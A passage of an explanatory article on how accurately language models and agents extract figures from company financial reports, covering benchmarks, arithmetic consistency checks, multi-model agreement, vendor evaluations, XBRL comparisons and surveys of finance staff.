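Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) dropped the category. Its closest replacement combines extraction with calculation, such as comparing how quickly Home Depot and Lowe's sell their inventory. The best model scored 81.8% on these questions, while the best score on financial modelling was 34.5%. The strongest models used the calculator more than any other tool.

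The grading also makes the overall score a poor estimate of extraction accuracy. Each question has several checks, some of which are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that the answer must include. If an agent gets a dealbreaker wrong, it receives no credit for the question, however many other figures it extracted correctly.

The test with the Dayforce question gives a better idea of how much of such work is extraction, because Wang and colleagues divided the work on its 928 questions into small steps and assigned points to each. Retrieval accounts for 29.5% of the points and calculation for 63.2%. In one question, the task is to project the growth of the subscription business of Udemy, an online learning company, under given assumptions. Only 5 of the 32 points are for identifying the inputs, one of which is already in the question.

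The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the points on average. That score, like the 69.47% on the Finance Agent Benchmark, comes mostly from tasks harder than looking up a company's revenue. FinRetrieval's questions are closer to that task, but the agents it tested are now about a year old.

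## Checks on extracted figures and reports from users

Someone who extracts figures from a new report usually has no correct answers to compare them with. But they can still check some of the figures against each other, because many of the numbers in accounts have to add up.

### Checking that the numbers add up

Here is a balance sheet for the invented company Norbeck Tools at 31 December, in millions of dollars:

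| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash | 610 | 540 |
| Receivables | 890 | 820 |
| Inventories | 700 | 660 |
| Total current assets | 2,200 | 2,020 |
| Property and equipment | 2,600 | 2,480 |
| Total assets | 4,800 | 4,500 |
| Total liabilities | 2,900 | 2,790 |
| Equity | 1,900 | 1,710 |

Three sums must hold for 2025:

610 + 890 + 700 = 2,200

2,200 + 2,600 = 4,800

2,900 + 1,900 = 4,800

If a model takes inventories from the 2024 column by mistake, the first sum comes to 2,160, 40 short of the stated subtotal. Software can detect this gap without access to the report, but can't identify from the gap alone which of the four numbers is wrong.

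If the model takes every figure from the 2024 column, all three sums hold. They also hold if it leaves out the scale everywhere, because multiplying every number by the same factor changes nothing:

if assets = liabilities + equity, then k × assets = k × liabilities + k × equity

This gap is serious because the chatbots in the Swiss test usually got the scale wrong for a whole table at once. The sums also fail as a check if the model calculated a missing number instead of reading it. If it calculates equity as assets minus liabilities, the third sum will hold even when the figures for assets and liabilities are wrong.

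Earnings per share can expose a scale error, because companies print the figure in plain dollars. Norbeck's net income of $402 million divided by earnings of $2.01 per share gives 200 million shares. If the model leaves out "million", the same division gives 200 shares, which is far too few. To check whether the model read the wrong column, a user can compare the new figures with those from last year's report. If total assets are exactly 4,500 again, the model has probably read the prior-year column.

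*Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) used sums to check figures extracted from the accounts of the Indian state of Karnataka, which have several levels of totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the tables from 1,054 pages in seven volumes. The detailed items added up to the total above them in 80% of 1,634 checks. Another 677 checks compared the same total in two kinds of table, and the figures agreed in 96% of them.

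One wrong entry is enough to make a long sum fail the check, so these rates don't measure the share of correct numbers. The checks were useful mainly because the software listed the page and row of each failure, so a person could review those places instead of all 1,054 pages.

### Asking a model to find the error

A language model might detect inconsistencies that nobody has written a rule for. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this on the financial statements of 43 large US companies, rebuilt from their XBRL tags. A program changed one number in each altered copy, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes meant that a total within a statement no longer matched the sum of its items. Others made net income differ between the income statement and the cash flow statement, or made one year's closing balance differ from the next year's opening balance.

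Fourteen models judged 62 altered sets of statements and 43 clean ones. The prompt listed common relationships to check and told the models to ignore small rounding differences. The table also includes a simple program with 15 fixed checks.

| Checker | Errors detected | False alarms on clean statements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Program with fixed checks | 51.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
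| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The last seven models called every set of statements wrong, so their verdicts contained no information.

Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had calculated a real difference but misinterpreted it, so the models' arithmetic was probably not the problem. The rebuilt statements left out many lines. For example, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventories came to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets were $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 reported the $16.8 billion difference as an inconsistency, but it consisted of current assets that the shortened statement did not list.

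The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because its checklist included simplified subtotals. Panda wrote another version that warns about omitted lines but did not use it to compare the models. The false-alarm rates therefore apply to this prompt and these shortened statements, and could be much lower with complete statements.

The fixed program had the same problem. On the full collection of 1,942 altered statements, its 15 checks detected every mismatch between statements but only 31% of the arithmetic errors within a statement. When Panda doubled the checks to 30, the program detected every error but also flagged every clean set. Checks on extracted figures can also flag correct ones, because a sum is a valid test only if the extraction includes every line that belongs in it.

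Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score overstates its ability to detect errors. For example, if the program raised $532 million by 0.5%, the result was $534.66 million, and the decimals stood out in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model detected 79.0% of the errors and still raised no false alarms. But the test included only 43 clean statements, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

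Panda also found that 119 of the altered numbers did not appear in the statements shown to the models, and excluded them from the scores because counting them would have penalised models for missing errors they could not see. Because of such problems, Panda presents the results as evidence about how to design these tests, not as a ranking of models.

The altered numbers in FinVerBench also differ from typical extraction errors. Changing one number by a few percent makes the accounts inconsistent, but using the wrong scale or column throughout does not. A model that did well on the benchmark could therefore still approve a complete set of last year's figures.

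### Comparing the answers of several models

Another way to check a figure is to extract it with several models and accept it if their results match. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four systems that extracted debt covenants (conditions in a loan agreement, such as a limit on total debt) from 10-K filings. Counting passages from the loan documents attached to the filings raised the share of filings recorded as having a covenant by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every system. Disagreement between any two systems changed by at most 0.30 points. The agreement rates therefore barely reflected a rule that shifted all the results in the same direction.

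When all four systems agreed that filings stated no threshold, other language models that read those filings judged that about 5% did state one. With a narrower definition of a covenant, the share was about 1%. These were mostly yes-or-no judgements, so the rates don't apply to amounts. But agents that query a database can also agree on a wrong figure if a misleading year label leads them all to it.

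Zhang and colleagues paired fixed rules with a language model in FinReporting. Two methods this different may be less likely to make the same mistake.

### Evaluations by cronn and Taktile

With an answer key, researchers can count errors that nobody would otherwise notice and isolate their causes. Such tests are less informative about daily work, in which customers send scans and incomplete accounts, each organisation has its own definitions, and people review the output. Two companies have published evaluations done in conditions closer to these, though both had a commercial interest in good results.

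The software firm cronn built an extraction system for North Data, a provider of company information, and described it on its own blog. Staff annotated 100 English annual reports by hand. The system searches each report for keywords, selects up to 100 pages and passes them to Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model. Its overall accuracy was 83.5%, but individual items varied widely:

| Item | Accuracy |
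|---|---:|
| Equity | 98% |
| Revenue | 95% |
| Cash | 95% |
| Liabilities | 75% |
| Current assets | 64% |
| Real estate | 60% |
| Receivables | 52% |
| Tax | 41% |

The overall figure also includes easy items such as the currency, which the system got right 99% of the time. The low score for tax may partly reflect a vague request, because a report can contain income tax, sales tax and deferred tax in different places. The system rarely invented numbers, and cronn attributes most errors to misreading real ones, including their scale.

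Accuracy was much lower for some of the best-known companies, at 50% for AstraZeneca and HSBC, 55% for Unilever and 65% for Barclays. cronn suspects that the unusual structure of these reports is the cause, because excerpt length made little difference in its tests. Each company's score is based on only about 20 values, but the results suggest that an average from small companies' reports may not apply to a large group's report.

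Taktile sells decision-making software to lenders. *FinSpread-Bench* (Klees and Eber, 2026) tested the company's agent on 84 documents from real lending cases, including annual accounts and part-year reports. The agent had to copy and convert the borrowers' figures into the lender's standard form, a task called financial spreading. The best setup used Gemini 3.1 Pro to read the documents and GPT-5.2 to do the reasoning, and it got 96.5% of the 1,312 fields right. Without a calculator, the same setup got 94.0%.

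Klees and Eber put human underwriters' score at about 89%, but do not explain how they measured it. As with Spörer's human baseline, the comparison depends on how much time people had and how strictly the test applied the rules. Many of the human errors came from applying ambiguous guidelines inconsistently or ignoring notes, so the test measures compliance with a lender's rules as well as reading.

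In most of the best setup's remaining errors, too, the agent found the right number but put it in the wrong field, for instance by treating long-term debt as short-term. When the document reader made a mistake, it usually assigned a figure to the wrong period and rarely got the digits wrong.

Smaller models failed more obviously, by returning incomplete forms, which a lender will notice. With Claude Haiku 4.5 doing the reasoning, only 34.1% of fields were right, and 59.5% of the outputs were incomplete. In the complete forms, 84.3% of fields were right, although these were probably the easier cases.

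### Comparisons with established data

Four accounting and finance researchers carried out a much larger comparison. One of them, Markelevich (2025), summarised it for XBRL US, an organisation that promotes XBRL. The researchers randomly selected 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and asked a language model for 26 items. The model received the accounts as plain text, as HTML (the format of web pages) or as XBRL data. The table shows error rates in percent. The overall rates come from *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026).

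| | Text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Items from the main statements | 16.99 | 14.70 | 9.46 |
| Items from the notes | 29.19 | 28.45 | 7.37 |
| All items | 18.24 | 15.75 | 9.19 |
| Scale errors | 8.16 | 5.81 | 0.11 |

Most of XBRL's overall benefit came from fewer scale errors. Without scale errors, the error rates would be about 10.1% for text, 9.9% for HTML and 9.1% for XBRL. As Markelevich told Lugo, XBRL amounts are in plain dollars, so the model doesn't need to find a scale statement. XBRL helped more with the notes than with the main statements, but the overall rates imply that only about a tenth of the requests were for figures from the notes.

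Markelevich mentions commercial databases but doesn't name them or say whether they served as the answer key. If the key came from XBRL data, the XBRL runs had an advantage. Some of the other findings are still valuable because the sample is large. Errors were more common for larger and more complex companies, as in cronn's evaluation, and hallucinations stayed below 2%. A newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes than the earlier one in some areas, especially with HTML, so anyone who updates the model behind a working system should test it again.

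In *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures*, Liu, Cheng and Lai (2026) used a GPT-4.1 model to extract segment figures from 7,653 10-K filings. They checked three random samples of 100 values by hand against the filings. Accuracy was 97%, 91% and 94% for main segments, and 86%, 77% and 88% for breakdowns within a segment, such as Adobe's sales of individual product groups.

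These rates measure precision, because Liu and colleagues sampled from values the model had returned. The rates do not show how many segment figures the model missed, and missed figures were the main problem in MultiFinGround.

Liu and colleagues also found gaps in Compustat, a commercial database that accounting researchers often use. Its segment data had no record for the pipeline company Kinder Morgan in 2017, although the company's 10-K reports segments. Compustat also typically omits breakdowns like Adobe's. A figure that a model returns may therefore be correct even if such a database lacks it.

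Central banks have similar trouble with their own data. Elgg, Park and colleagues report in *Leveraging corporate financial statements for policy insights* that important inaccuracies can arise when companies' accounts enter general databases, even if auditors have approved the accounts. Statisticians often have to correct such data by hand or discard them. The Bank for International Settlements, where several of these researchers work, has also explored extraction with language models through Project Gaia, which aims to help analysts find climate data in company reports. Error rates from central banks for ordinary accounting figures would be useful, but none seem to be available.

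### Surveys of finance staff and executives

Surveys cover wrong answers that have already passed any review an organisation has. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026), an article in the trade publication Accounting Today, reports on a survey in which 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or outside audiences.

The 26% cannot serve as an error rate for extraction because it is a share of executives, not of figures, and the errors can come from any use of AI. An executive whose company once published a faulty AI-written sentence counts the same as one whose company publishes wrong revenue every quarter.

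Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams, surveyed its users. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The headline overstates this result, because the survey asked individuals what they believed and included errors that never left the firm. Randall gives the number of users (75,000) but not the number who responded. Macabacus also has a reason to draw attention to the problem, since its marketing chief argues that firms need more safeguards.

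In the survey, 85% of respondents said they spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated models and content before the work goes to a client. This checking can use up much of the time that automatic extraction saves, but a test that reports only accuracy doesn't measure it.

Nearly half of the 62%, or about 29% of all respondents, answered "probably, but no one noticed". The 38% who were confident that no error had got through may be wrong, because a prior-year figure with the right label looks normal in a client presentation.
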